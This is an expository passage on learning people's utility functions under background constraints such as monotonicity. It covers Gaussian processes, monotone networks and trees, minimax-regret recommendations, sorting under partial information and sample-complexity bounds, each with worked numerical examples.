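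A hard constraint also makes computation harder. The simplest method is to draw utility functions from the original prior and discard those that break the constraint. If the prior treats ten outcomes alike and the constraint ranks all ten in a fixed order, only one draw in 3,628,800 is kept on average. Practical samplers instead move in small steps among utility functions that satisfy the constraint, for example by changing one utility at a time and keeping it between the current values of its neighbours in the ranking.

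Chajewska and colleagues met the same problem with answers to standard gambles. Their prior was a Gaussian, cut off to keep every utility between 0 and 1. Each answer from a woman rules out part of this prior and leaves a "strip" of a Gaussian, which lacks the convenient formulas of the original. Their program approximates the strip with a new Gaussian. It refits the distribution of the utility the woman was asked about and leaves unchanged how the other utilities depend on it. The program uses this approximation to choose the next question, but uses the exact distribution to decide when to stop. The same approximation should work for a constraint such as u₃ ≥ u₂, since the difference between two jointly Gaussian utilities is itself Gaussian.

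### Choices as constraints

Inequalities can also come from watching what someone does. Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit (2001), in *Learning an Agent’s Utility Function by Observing Behavior*, assume that people choose the action with the highest expected utility and that the learner knows the probabilities. If someone picks a treatment with an 80% chance of mild pain and a 20% chance of severe pain over a treatment that leaves moderate pain for certain, then

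0.8u₃ + 0.2u₁ ≥ u₂.

This is linear in the utilities, so it narrows the set of feasible utility functions just as a background constraint does. The learner then uses a prior to select a likely utility function from those that remain.

A sequence of decisions is harder to use if the learner sees only some of them, a problem that Hansen, Lok and Poulsen (2005) address in *Learning Utility Functions by Imputing*. Suppose that a person's first choice leads to a second one, which the learner doesn't see, between gambles worth 0.3u₁ + 0.7u₂ and 0.6u₁ + 0.4u₂. The first choice is worth the larger of these, which is not a linear expression, so the method takes the larger coefficient of each utility and uses 0.6u₁ + 0.7u₂ as an upper bound. If both utilities are 0.5, the first choice is worth 0.5 and the bound is 0.65. The looser inequality never excludes the person's real utility function, but it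 also allows many that could not explain the behaviour.

Hansen and colleagues guessed the unseen decisions from the ones they had seen, which made it unnecessary to loosen the inequalities. In their simulations, this method was more accurate and learned faster than FLUF, an earlier program that did loosen them. However, a wrong guess can rule out the real utility function.

FLUF can also pick one utility function without a prior. It returns the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the feasible set, on the reasoning that points near the edges are more likely to be there only because of the loosening.

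All these methods have trouble with inconsistent behaviour. If someone chooses A over B on Monday and B over A on Tuesday, the two inequalities together force A and B to have equal utility. With enough such conflicts, the only utility functions left are ones that fit any behaviour, such as one that gives every outcome the same utility. *Utility Extraction* makes this point about methods that assume consistency, and credits Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen with the first algorithms that treat inconsistent choices as random departures from an underlying utility function.

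### Gaussian processes

When attributes vary continuously, the possible outcomes can't be listed, but a learner can use a Gaussian process as a prior over whole utility functions. Under this prior, the utilities at any finite set of points have a joint Gaussian distribution, and nearby points tend to have similar utilities. The prior allows almost any smooth shape, including ones that violate monotonicity.

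In *Gaussian Processes with Monotonicity Constraints for Preference Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, Chin, Manzie and colleagues consider an engineer tuning a controller to settle quickly without overshooting its target. An ordinary Gaussian process fitted to the engineer's comparisons can have regions where the engineer seems willing to accept more overshoot in return for slower settling. An earlier remedy added imaginary observations with positive slope, but Chin and colleagues note that this doesn't guarantee that the fitted function rises everywhere.

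Their own method does guarantee it, and works as follows:

1. Fit a linear utility function with positive weights to the comparisons.
2. Fit a Gaussian process that starts from the linear function and bends it to match the comparisons better.
3. Blend the two, giving the linear function a share α and the Gaussian process a share 1 − α, with α just large enough that the result rises everywhere.

Some α always works, because α = 1 gives back the linear function. Chin and colleagues prove that the fit to the observed comparisons gets worse as α grows, so they want α to be small. If the linear function has slope b in some direction, and the bending in step 2 lowers that slope by g at the worst point, the blend has a slope of at least b − (1 − α)g. For this to be positive, α must be greater than 1 − b/g. With b = 0.5 and g = 0.8, α must be greater than 0.375.

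The method's weakness is that one α applies everywhere, so a single bad region flattens the whole function, including parts where the Gaussian process was already rising and fitted well. Finding the worst point also requires a search over all possible outcomes. An exhaustive search is easy with two attributes but quickly becomes impractical as attributes are added.

The test was a simulation of one engineer with a known utility function over two attributes. In each of 1,000 runs, the learner saw 90 noisy comparisons between points on a 5 × 5 grid, and then predicted all 3,240 comparisons on a finer 9 × 9 grid. The average accuracy was:

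| Estimate | One option dominates (1,944 pairs) | Neither dominates (1,296 pairs) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process without the guarantee | 98.43% | 89.32% | 94.79% |
| Blend | 100% | 85.93% | 94.37% |
| Linear function | 100% | 76.76% | 90.70% |

The blend is much better than the linear function but slightly worse overall than the unconstrained Gaussian process. Compared with that process, it gains 1.6 percentage points on pairs whose order monotonicity determines and loses 3.4 on the others, which are the ones a person needs advice about. It did better overall in 212 of the 1,000 runs. The comparison is somewhat biased against the constraint, because the Gaussian process in the top row already uses the background knowledge by starting from a linear function with positive weights. Ruling out absurd recommendations is still a reason to want the guarantee, but these results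 give little reason to expect better predictions from it.

### A preference that rises and then falls

*Learning Personalized Thermal Preferences via Bayesian Active Learning with Unimodality Constraints* (Awalgaonkar, Bilionis and colleagues, 2019) uses a Gaussian process to learn what temperature an office worker likes best. It constrains utility to rise with temperature to a single peak, somewhere between 20 and 28 °C, and then fall.

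They first considered asking people to compare two temperatures, but changing the temperature in their offices took about half an hour, and by then people were likely to have forgotten what the first one felt like. So the system asks whether the person would prefer it warmer, would prefer it cooler, or is satisfied, and treats the answer as information about the slope of the utility function. "Warmer" means utility is rising at the current temperature, "cooler" means it is falling, and "satisfied" means it is flat.

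The constraint lets the system learn more from each of these answers. If utility is rising at 22 °C and there is only one peak, the peak must be above 22 °C, so the system never needs to ask about anything colder. With error-free answers, it could narrow an 8-degree range to half a degree in four questions by halving the range each time. Awalgaonkar and colleagues report needing between 5 and 11 answers with three simulated occupants and six real ones. They contrast this with an earlier model that needed more than 90 votes from one person, although that model estimated how satisfied the person would be at every temperature, which is a bigger task than finding the best one.

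### Networks and trees that are monotone by design

A neural network passes the attributes through several layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a fixed curve to each sum. If the curve never falls and no weight is negative, raising an attribute can't lower any value in the later layers, including the output. Training takes almost as little computation as for an ordinary network, because the program can keep the weights nonnegative by, for example, storing each one as the square of another number. The designer can leave some attributes unconstrained by allowing negative weights on those attributes where they enter the network, provided the later weights stay nonnegative.

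The choice of curve limits which preferences the network can represent. The most common curve, the rectified linear unit, is 0 for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. A network built from these units with nonnegative weights can only bend upwards, so it can represent increasing returns but not diminishing ones. It cannot represent the preferences of someone who takes $36 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. Adding units that bend the other way solves this. So does a design that computes groups of weighted sums with nonnegative weights, takes the smallest sum in each group and then takes the largest of those. With a single group, for instance, the network can return the number of left gloves or the number of right gloves, whichever is smaller, which suits a person who wants pairs.

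Another option is a decision tree, which splits outcomes at thresholds, such as a price of $250, and gives all outcomes at the end of a branch the same utility. A tree ensemble sums many small trees, and the sum is monotone if every tree is. XGBoost and LightGBM, two widely used free software libraries, let the user set a direction for each attribute. In the basic version of the method, the program rejects any split on price that would give the cheaper side a lower value. If it accepts a split that gives cheap flights 0.6 and expensive ones 0.4, the midpoint of 0.5 becomes the minimum for every later branch on the cheap side and the maximum for every later branch on the expensive side.

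This adds very little computing time, but it is stricter than monotonicity requires. In that tree, a two-hour expensive flight can't score above 0.5 and a twenty-hour cheap one can't score below 0.5, although neither dominates the other. Later trees can partly make up for this. Trees also produce flat steps, so many outcomes get the same score.

All of these designs impose a hard constraint. Penalising violations during training, or starting a network from expert rules and then revising them by training on data, gives a soft constraint.

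### Choosing while many utility functions remain feasible

An adviser often has to recommend something while the feasible set is still large. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, propose choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss. For a set U of feasible utility functions, the maximum regret of option x is

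MR(x) = the largest value of u(x′) − u(x), over every u in U and every available option x′.

The maximum regret of an option x is the most that the person could lose by getting x instead of their own best option. The adviser recommends the option with the smallest maximum regret, which is called the minimax regret choice.

Suppose a patient's answers place the utility of severe pain between 0.5 and 0.6, moderate pain between 0.6 and 0.8, and mild pain between 0.6 and 1. Treatment A leaves moderate pain for certain. Treatment B gives an even chance of severe or mild pain. If the adviser ignores the background constraint, the worst case for A has moderate pain at 0.6, severe pain at 0.6 and mild pain at 1. A is then worth 0.6 and B is worth 0.8, so the regret of A is 0.2. The worst case for B has moderate pain at 0.8, severe pain at 0.5 and mild pain at 0.6. A is then worth 0.8 and B is worth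 0.55, so the regret of B is 0.25. The adviser recommends A because its worst-case regret is lower.

But in the worst case for B, the patient prefers moderate pain to mild pain, and the constraint rules this out. If moderate pain has a utility of 0.8, mild pain must have a utility of at least 0.8, so B is worth at least 0.65.

| What the adviser uses | Maximum regret of A | Maximum regret of B | Recommendation |
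|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's answers | 0.20 | 0.25 | A |
| The answers and the constraint | 0.20 | 0.15 | B |

Neither treatment dominates the other, so the constraint does not rank them directly. It changes the recommendation by ruling out the kind of patient who would have lost most from B.

If each option has only its own upper and lower bounds, the most someone could lose by getting x instead of x′ is the upper bound of x′ minus the lower bound of x. A background constraint ties utilities together, so the adviser has to solve a linear program for each pair of options instead. The worst case always lies at a corner of the feasible set, but large problems have too many corners to check. Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani note in *Simultaneous Elicitation of Preference Features and Utility* that the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of attributes.

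To avoid this, the program considers only the rivals that matter. It finds the best option against a short list of rivals, adds the rival that would cause the most regret, and repeats until no new rival increases the regret. In a car rental problem with about 62 billion possible configurations, Boutilier and colleagues found the minimax regret choice in 15 seconds on an ordinary computer of the time, after adding only 63 rivals. A housing problem with 48 million configurations took half a second and seven rivals. Both problems had separate bounds and a utility function that was a sum of terms, each involving only a few attributes. Without that structure, neither calculation would have been practical.

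Critics consider minimax regret too cautious because it gives an unlikely utility function as much influence as a likely one. The alternative is to average over the feasible set. If every feasible utility function is equally likely, the constraint changes A's average value from 0.70 to 0.689 and B's from 0.675 to 0.697, so averaging also switches to B, though only narrowly. Boutilier and colleagues reply that good priors over utility functions are hard to obtain, and that some clients want a guarantee. They mention companies buying supplies, which worried about missing savings even when that was unlikely. The guarantee covers only people whose utility functions are in the feasible set. If a patient prefers moderate pain to mild pain, perhaps because the drug that relieves it causes constant nausea, the loss from choosing B could be 0.25, above the guaranteed maximum of 0.15.

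## How many questions a constraint answers in advance

A hard constraint makes some of the learner's questions unnecessary. The number saved is easiest to count when the person never makes mistakes and is never indifferent, and the learner only has to find the person's ranking of the outcomes.

### Counting the rankings that remain

There are n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 possible rankings of n outcomes. Any yes-or-no question splits the remaining rankings into two groups, at least one of which contains half of them or more. If the person's ranking is always in the larger group, k questions reduce the number of possible rankings by at most a factor of 2ᵏ. The learner therefore needs at least log₂(n!) questions in the worst case to identify the ranking. Each halving of the possibilities is one bit of information, so in this worst case each answer yields at most one bit.

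A full ranking that respects all the constraints is a linear extension of them. In *Tight Bounds for Sorting Under Partial Information*, van der Hoog and Rutschmann (2024) write e(P) for the number of linear extensions of a set of constraints P. The learner only has to find the right linear extension, so the lower bound on the number of comparisons falls from log₂(n!) to log₂ e(P).

The simplified prenatal model had 22 outcomes. Since 22! is about 1.1 × 10²¹, a full ranking takes 69.9 bits, or at least 70 questions. Suppose the learner starts with the constraint that a woman prefers a healthy birth without testing to the birth of a child with Down's syndrome without testing. Swapping these two outcomes turns every ranking that satisfies the constraint into one that violates it, so exactly half of the rankings satisfy it and the bound falls to 69. The best possible interview also gets shorter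 by exactly one question. Without the constraint, the first question has to compare some pair of outcomes, and all pairs are equivalent at that point, so the constraint replaces that question.

The number of questions a constraint saves need not grow in proportion to its number of inequalities. In the full model of 108 outcomes, a complete ranking takes about 578 bits. The ceteris paribus reading of the healthy-baby assumption gives 18 inequalities. No outcome appears in more than one of them, so each halves the number of possible rankings, and together they save 18 bits. The totalitarian reading gives 324 inequalities, which determine which 18 of the 36 births rank above the other 18. There are 9,075,135,300 ways to choose those 18, so this reading saves 33 bits, which is less than twice the saving from 18 times as many inequalities.

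### Nine flights

Dominance does better when the outcomes form a grid. Suppose flights cost $200, $250 or $300 and take three, five or seven hours, and the traveller prefers cheaper and faster flights. The nine flights make 36 pairs, and dominance settles 27 of them. Of the 362,880 possible rankings, 42 are consistent with dominance, so the lower bound falls from 19 questions to 6.

The 42 comes from the hook length formula, which counts the linear extensions of any two-attribute grid. The formula gives each flight a count of one for itself, plus one for each more expensive flight of the same duration and each slower flight at the same price. The best flight's count is 5, the worst flight's is 1, and the others are 4, 4, 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2. Dividing 9! (362,880) by the product of the nine counts (8,640) gives 42.

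Six questions are also enough, if the learner chooses them well. Here is the interview for a traveller who always puts time before money:

| Question | Answer | Rankings left |
|---|---|---|
| Three hours for $250, or five hours for $200? | Three hours | 21 |
| Five hours for $300, or seven hours for $250? | Five hours | 11 |
| Three hours for $300, or five hours for $250? | Three hours | 7 |
| Five hours for $250, or seven hours for $200? | Five hours | 4 |
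| Three hours for $300, or five hours for $200? | Three hours | 2 |
| Five hours for $300, or seven hours for $200? | Five hours | 1 |

Dominance left nine pairs undecided, and the other three follow from these answers. The later questions depend on the earlier answers, but a learner can always finish within six questions.

On a larger grid, the constraint saves more questions, but more also remain to be asked. With ten prices and ten durations, it reduces the bound for 100 flights from 525 questions to 209. At 40 seconds each, the average for a pairwise choice in the Jordanian health survey, answering them would take just over two hours instead of nearly six. Few travellers would answer questions for even two hours, and learners that assume only monotonicity need many more questions as attributes are added.

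### How close a learner can come to the bound

In 1976 the computer scientist Michael Fredman asked how well one can choose comparisons when part of the order is already known, a problem called sorting under partial information. Cardinal, Fiorini and colleagues (2009), in *Sorting under Partial Information (without the Ellipsoid Algorithm)*, credit Fredman with a method that never needs more than log₂ e(P) + 2n comparisons. The extra 2n matters little when the constraints are weak. For the nine flights, though, the guarantee is 23 questions, more than the 19 a learner needs with no constraint.

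To come within a fixed multiple of log₂ e(P) questions, whatever the constraints are, the learner needs questions that split the remaining rankings fairly evenly. An exactly even split isn't always possible. If a patient prefers mild pain to severe pain and the learner doesn't know how nausea compares with either, three rankings remain, and any useful question splits them one against two. In 1984 Jeff Kahn and Michael Saks proved that there is always a question for which each answer fits at least 3/11 of the remaining rankings. Either answer then leaves at most 8/11 of them, so about 2.18 × log₂ e(P) questions are enough.

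The 1/3–2/3 conjecture is that the guaranteed share is really a third, which would reduce the multiple to 1.71. It is still open in general. Aires, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Infinite Barrier in the 1/3–2/3 Conjecture*, made the first general progress in over 30 years, though they describe the gain over the previous share of about 27.6% as microscopic. Progress took so long partly because the conjecture is false for infinite sets of outcomes, and earlier proof techniques couldn't exploit the difference between a finite list and an infinite one. In an endless list where each outcome is unranked only against its two immediate neighbours, every useful question splits the rankings 27.6 to 72.4 in the limit. If the list has ends, the pairs there split about 38 to 62.

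*Balance Constants, Majority Cycles, and the Gold Partition Conjecture through Fourteen Elements* (Gupta, 2026) confirms the conjecture for every set of constraints on up to 14 outcomes. The conjecture therefore holds throughout the interview about the nine flights, because each answer only adds another constraint on the same nine.

Very large problems are easier in this respect. The width of a set of constraints is the size of the largest group of outcomes in which no two are ranked against each other, which is ten for the 100 flights. Aires (2026), in *Proof of the Kahn–Saks Conjecture*, proved that as the width grows, the best available question approaches an even split. The same is true when just one outcome is unranked against many others, by an argument in *Variance vs. range for linear extensions* (Aires and Kahn, 2025). A learner that picks its questions well should therefore get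 nearly as much information as possible from each answer until every outcome has only a few unsettled comparisons left. The theorem doesn't establish whether a width of ten, or a thousand, is large enough for this.

Finding the good question is a separate difficulty. Kahn and Saks's method has to count linear extensions, and nobody knows a fast way to do that exactly for every large problem. Later methods avoid the count, at the price of a weaker guarantee:

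| Method | Guaranteed maximum | 9 flights (9 open pairs) | 100 flights (2,025 open pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fredman | log₂ e(P) + 2n | 23 | 408 |
| Kahn and Saks | 2.18 × log₂ e(P) | 12 | 454 |
| Kahn and Kim | 9.82 × log₂ e(P) | 53 | 2,048 |
| Cardinal and colleagues | 15.09 × log₂ e(P) | 81 | 3,147 |

The fast methods in the last two rows have no useful guarantee here, because asking about every open pair would take fewer questions than their bounds allow. They may do much better in practice, and Cardinal and colleagues also have a version that comes close to log₂ e(P) questions when the constraints leave a lot to learn.

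Recent work has mostly reduced computing time. *Sorting under Partial Information with Optimal Preprocessing Time via Unified Bound Heaps* (Rutschmann, 2026) gives a method whose preparation time is proportional to the number of constraints, and whose sorting time and number of comparisons are proportional to log₂ e(P). No method can improve on any of these by more than a constant factor. The core method lists the items in any order that respects the constraints and loads them into a heap, a data structure that repeatedly returns the remaining item that comes first in the sorted order. The heap works fastest when that item was near a recently returned one in the original list. The core method keeps no information from the constraints apart from this list.

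An interview with 15 times the minimum number of questions would be impossible for a patient, though a constant factor like that may not matter much when a computer sorts a million records. The interviewer's program also has most of a minute to compute while the patient considers each question. It should probably draw a large random sample of linear extensions and ask about the pair that splits the sample most evenly. Cardinal and colleagues mention this approach and set it aside as too slow for sorting, but speed is much less of a problem in an interview about a few dozen outcomes.

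### Numerical utilities and linear weights

The same count applies when the learner wants numbers. The cube of possible utilities for n outcomes divides into n! pieces of equal volume, one for each ranking. A constraint keeps the pieces that belong to its linear extensions, so

share of the volume left = e(P)/n!.

For the three levels of pain, whose order the learner knew completely, the share was 1/6. For the nine flights it is 42/362,880, or 1/8,640, which saves 13 bits.

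The saving stays at about 13 bits however accurately the learner wants to know the utilities. To place each of the nine utilities in an interval of width 0.01, the learner needs about 60 bits without the constraint and 47 with it. For intervals of width 0.001, it needs 90 and 77. Some of the saving comes from knowing which flights are best and worst, which the learner already knows if the utility scale sets the best at 1 and the worst at 0. Monotonicity then leaves 42 of the 5,040 rankings of the other seven flights, so it saves only 7 bits.

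With a linear utility function, the background knowledge is the sign of each weight. If each of d weights could be anywhere from −1 to 1, knowing the signs leaves 1/2ᵈ of the volume and saves d bits, again regardless of how precisely the weights must be learned. For six attributes, placing every weight in an interval of width 0.01 takes 46 bits without the signs and 40 with them. At a width of 0.001, it takes 66 and 60. The million outcomes described by six attributes with ten levels each needed 5.4 million inequalities between neighbours, but if utility is linear, all of those together give only as much information as six answers. A learner without the constraint could get the same information from six comparisons, each between two outcomes that differ on one attribute, and would use most of its questions to learn the sizes of the weights.

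The constraint doesn't save even those six questions if people can reply with numbers. Blum, Jackson and colleagues (2004), in *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning*, study auctions in which an auctioneer asks bidders how much they would pay for various bundles of items. They assume free disposal, meaning bidders can throw away what they don't want, so adding items to a bundle never lowers its value. If a bidder's valuation is linear, the auctioneer can learn it by asking how much the bidder would pay for each item separately. Each reply gives both the sign and the size of an item's value, so knowing the signs in advance saves no questions.

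### When the learner would not have asked

An adviser rarely needs the whole ranking. It needs one answer to choose between a three-hour flight for $280 and a five-hour flight for $200, with or without monotonicity. If it knows nothing about the user's preferences, it needs m − 1 comparisons to find the best flight on a list of m. Monotonicity removes one comparison for each dominated flight on the list. If the booking site has already removed those flights, the constraint doesn't reduce the number of comparisons, although it still holds for every pair of outcomes it covers.

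The saving can also be far larger than a count of rankings would suggest. Blum and colleagues describe a collector who would pay $100 for a complete set of items but no more than $50 for a set with one item missing. A rival bidder would pay at most $50 for the complete set. If there are 20 items, the auctioneer can ask the collector about the full set and each of the 20 sets with one item missing, and ask the rival about the full set, for a total of 22 questions. By free disposal, no smaller bundle can be worth more than $50 to either bidder, so no way of splitting the items is worth more than the collector's $100 for the full set. The auctioneer can therefore give the collector everything without asking about the other bundles, of which there are about a million. Without free disposal, either bidder might value one of those bundles very highly, so the auctioneer would have to ask about each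 one.

### When earlier users have already given the answer

So far the learner has treated all rankings as equally likely. If the prior instead comes from other people's preferences, a constraint that keeps a share p of the prior probability saves log₂(1/p) bits. If the prior gives even odds that a woman prefers one birth to another, learning the answer in advance saves one bit. If the prior puts the probability at 98%, learning that she does saves only 0.03 bits. The constraints that experts feel surest about therefore often add the least to a good database.

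The decision trees in the prenatal study are an extreme case. Chajewska and colleagues score each possible question by how much it reduces entropy, which is roughly the average number of bits the program still needs to identify a woman's cluster:

gain = I − p(yes) × I(yes) − p(no) × I(no),

where I is the entropy before the question, and I(yes) and I(no) are the entropies after each answer. A question that every woman in the database would answer alike has a gain of zero, which is why the trees leave it out. With only four clusters, the entropy starts at no more than 2 bits, compared with the 70 bits of a full ranking. The database and the narrower goal of picking a plan have removed nearly everything that a constraint could have saved.

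A monotonicity rule cannot answer most of the questions in the trees. In the tree for teenage mothers, three questions compare the same outcome, the birth of a child with Down's syndrome after no testing, with gambles at different probabilities. The condition is so rare at that age that only an extreme utility for this outcome changes the best plan. The choice of plan therefore depends on how far the utility of this outcome falls below that of a healthy birth, which the healthy-baby assumption does not specify.

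A database doesn't make a hard constraint completely redundant. Even if all 55 women had preferred the healthy baby, the sample would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with about 5% of women having the opposite preference. The hard constraint rules out that preference, which the database only makes improbable. If a woman does have it, the constraint saves only a fraction of a question and gets her preference wrong.

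## Learning when monotonicity is the only assumption

In the interview about 100 flights, a learner that assumed monotonicity still had to ask at least 209 questions, even though the flights had only two attributes. Adding attributes makes dominance rarer, because one outcome dominates another only if it is at least as good on every attribute. One flight dominates the other in 59% of the flight pairs, but with ten yes-or-no attributes, one outcome dominates the other in only 11% of pairs. A learner that assumes only monotonicity has to learn the preferences in the remaining pairs by asking questions.

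### Outcomes that monotonicity leaves unranked

Suppose a flat can have any of ten features, such as a balcony or a lift, and a tenant would rather have each feature than not. Of the 1,024 possible flats, 252 have exactly five features. None of these 252 dominates another, because any two of them each have a feature the other lacks. A monotone utility function can assign 0 to every flat with fewer than five features, 1 to every flat with more than five, and any values between 0 and 1 to the 252.

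Every ranking of those 252 flats is therefore possible. By the counting argument used for the flights, a learner needs at least 1,653 questions in the worst case to find the right ranking. At 40 seconds each, the questions would take more than 18 hours. Mathematicians call a set of outcomes like this an antichain. With 20 features, the largest antichain contains 184,756 flats.

Learning theorists measure the flexibility of a hypothesis class by its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class of utility functions shatters a set of comparisons if, for every possible pattern of answers, some function in the class produces that pattern. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. In the flats example, we can compare one five-feature flat with each of the other 251 five-feature flats. Each of those can be better or worse than the first, whatever the answers about the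 rest, so monotone utility functions shatter this set of 251 comparisons and have a VC dimension of at least 251.

Chase and Prasad (2018), in *Learning Time Dependent Choice*, explain why this number matters. A class is learnable, in the sense that some fixed number of answers is enough for every function in it and every way of drawing the comparisons, only if its VC dimension V is finite. If people make no mistakes, the best possible learner then needs a number of answers proportional to

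(V + log(1/δ))/ε,

where ε and δ are the permitted error and chance of failure, as in the formula for linear utility. For linear utility with ten attributes, V is between 9 and 11. A learner that assumes only monotonicity therefore needs roughly 25 times as many answers about the flats as one that can also assume linearity.

If attributes vary continuously, the VC dimension of monotone utility functions is infinite, even with two attributes. For example, a list of flights can be arbitrarily long, with each flight slightly faster and slightly more expensive than the one before. No flight dominates another, so a monotone utility function can rank them in any order. No fixed number of answers is therefore enough to learn every traveller's preferences under every way of drawing the comparisons.

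### Predicting what people buy

The VC dimension applies to yes-or-no answers, and the corresponding measure for numbers is the fat-shattering dimension, which also requires a margin. A class shatters a set of outcomes with margin γ if each outcome has a reference level such that, for every pattern of "above" and "below", some function in the class is at least γ above or below each level as the pattern requires. With utilities between 0 and 1, a monotone function can give the flights in the row any pattern of 0s and 1s. Each value is then half a point above or below the level 0.5, so the dimension is again infinite.

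Eyal Beigman and Rakesh Vohra studied this problem in 2006 for a learner that sees what someone buys at various prices and budgets. *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference* (Zadimoghaddam and Roth, 2012) summarises their result that the class of monotone utility functions has infinite fat-shattering dimension. This means that no algorithm, however long it runs, can guarantee useful predictions from a finite number of purchases under every distribution of prices and budgets. Beigman and Vohra also found that if the utility functions satisfy a condition that bounds their jumps, the dimension is finite and prediction is possible.

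Adding the assumption of diminishing returns doesn't help, because of a theorem that the economist Sydney Afriat proved in the 1960s. If any increasing utility function can explain a finite set of purchases, then so can an increasing one with diminishing returns, so the extra assumption never rules out purchases that monotonicity allows. Zadimoghaddam and Roth conclude that learning within this narrower class is as hopeless as learning with no restriction. It is easy to find a utility function that explains past purchases, but its description can be as long as the list of purchases, and it may be no help in predicting the next one.

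### Finding the best outcome for two people

An adviser usually needs only a good recommendation, which should take less information than a whole utility function, but even this can be too hard to find for two people. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a learner that has to find the outcome with the highest total utility for both. If the two people's utility functions can be any monotone functions, the number of bits they have to supply in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of attributes, even if the learner may fail a third of the time.

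Their proof uses the antichain of outcomes with half the attributes. Suppose that every flat a couple can afford has exactly five of the ten features. Each partner has a list of acceptable flats, and assigns those a utility of 1 and the other affordable flats a utility of 0. The highest total utility is 2 if some flat is on both lists, and otherwise at most 1, so finding the best flat reveals whether the lists overlap. Computer scientists have long known that, in the worst case, two people who each hold a list must exchange a number of bits proportional to the number of possible entries to determine this. There are 252 possible entries with ten features and 184,756 with 20.

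The proof depends on there being two people. A tenant choosing alone could name a favourite flat in eight bits, since there are only 252 flats. In a couple, neither partner knows which of their own favourites the other shares. A lone tenant can still be hard to help if they can only compare flats. If one flat has a utility of 1 and the rest have 0, each comparison tests two flats, so the learner may need 126 comparisons to find the good one.

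With continuous attributes, the same argument proves more than the theorem requires. Zilberstein and colleagues take the available outcomes to be all the points on part of a sphere, where no point dominates another. Even with two attributes, where the outcomes form a quarter of a circle, the couple's lists can contain any number of points, so there is no limit to the number of bits.

These worst-case results depend on strange preferences. Both partners love certain flats and see no value in others that differ by a single swap of features, so a learner can't tell when it is getting close to one they love. Real tenants who love one flat usually like similar ones. The proofs show that monotonicity does not guarantee this regularity, so the learner has to assume it separately.

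### What unlimited answers can recover

Economists have reached a more encouraging conclusion by asking what happens as the number of answers grows without limit. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, consider an experimenter who offers someone an ever longer series of choices between two options. They prove that any sequence of preferences that fits the choices converges to the person's real preference under three main conditions:

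- The preference is continuous, so if one option is strictly better than another, options very close to the first are strictly better than options very close to the second.
- The preference is locally strict. Whenever x is at least as good as y, there are options as close as one likes to x and y for which the first is strictly better.
- The questions eventually come close to every possible pair of options.

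A person who is indifferent between two options may pick either, so choice data alone could never reject the hypothesis that someone is indifferent between everything. Local strictness rules out this hypothesis, and it follows from monotonicity if monotonicity means that more of everything is strictly better. In that case, whenever x is at least as good as y, x with a little more of everything is strictly better than y, as local strictness requires.

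In a second version of the model, people can make mistakes. The experimenter draws the pairs at random and selects the preference that disagrees with the fewest observed choices. This estimate still converges if the person is more likely to choose the better option than the worse one, even if the experimenter doesn't know how likely mistakes are.

Recovering a person's preference does not always recover their utility function. Dividing any utility function by 2, then by 3, then by 4, and so on produces a sequence of functions that all imply the same choices, but the sequence converges to zero everywhere, which represents complete indifference. In *Recovering Utility*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) avoid such failures by studying options that pay different sums of money in different circumstances, and they assume that a person prefers an option that pays more in every circumstance.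 In that setting, an experiment that recovers the preference also recovers the utility function under expected utility and several more general theories. For someone who maximises expected utility, the experiment recovers both how likely they think each circumstance is and how much they value each sum of money.

This seems to contradict the infinite dimensions and the exponential bound. The 0-or-1 utilities in the couple's problem violate the economists' conditions because they jump and are mostly constant. But if we smoothed the jumps and added a slight upward slope, the utilities would satisfy the conditions and the best flat would not be much easier to find.

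The results are compatible because they concern different guarantees. Chambers and colleagues show that the estimate for each person eventually becomes accurate, but the number of answers this takes can depend on the person. Learnability requires a single number of answers that is enough for everyone. For any number the experimenter chooses, some continuous, monotone preference has details too fine to detect with that many questions. A doctor who assumes only monotonicity therefore can't know in advance how many questions an interview needs.

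### How fast the error falls

Isotonic regression, which finds the monotone function closest to a set of noisy ratings, gives a more practical measure of the difficulty. Han, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Isotonic regression in general dimensions*, work out how quickly its average squared error falls when the outcomes form a regular grid and the learner has one rating of each. The rates below are for the worst case and ignore logarithmic factors:

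| Attributes | Error falls in proportion to | Ratings needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−2/3) | 2.8 times as many |
| 2 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as many |
| 3 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times as many |
| 6 | n^(−1/6) | 64 times as many |
| 10 | n^(−1/10) | 1,024 times as many |

Han and colleagues prove that no other method can improve on these worst-case rates by more than logarithmic factors. The slow rates therefore result from assuming only monotonicity. With a linear utility function, the error falls in proportion to 1/n, so doubling the number of ratings halves the error for any number of attributes.

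Monotonicity helps learning more when outcomes form long chains than when they form large antichains. In a chain, each outcome dominates the next, so a rating of one outcome helps to correct the ratings of its neighbours. In an antichain, a rating of one outcome places no direct limit on any other. A million outcomes that differ on a single attribute form one chain. If they are instead all the combinations of six attributes with ten levels each, the longest chain contains only 55 outcomes, and the largest antichain contains 55,252.

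Simple preferences help less than one might expect. If someone is indifferent between all the outcomes, the average of n ratings has an error proportional to 1/n. Isotonic regression does not assume that the preference is this simple, so it fits some of the noise. Han and colleagues show that with d attributes, where d is at least three, its error in this case falls no faster than n^(−2/d). With six attributes, halving the error takes eight times as many ratings, even though the only thing to learn is a single number.

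Assuming additivity speeds up learning much more than assuming monotonicity does. If utility is a sum of separate increasing curves, one for each attribute, the error falls at the one-attribute rate of n^(−2/3) however many attributes there are, although the error at any given n still grows with their number. If additivity is justified, a learner can avoid the slowest rates in the table without assuming that each curve is a straight line.

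### Learning linear utilities

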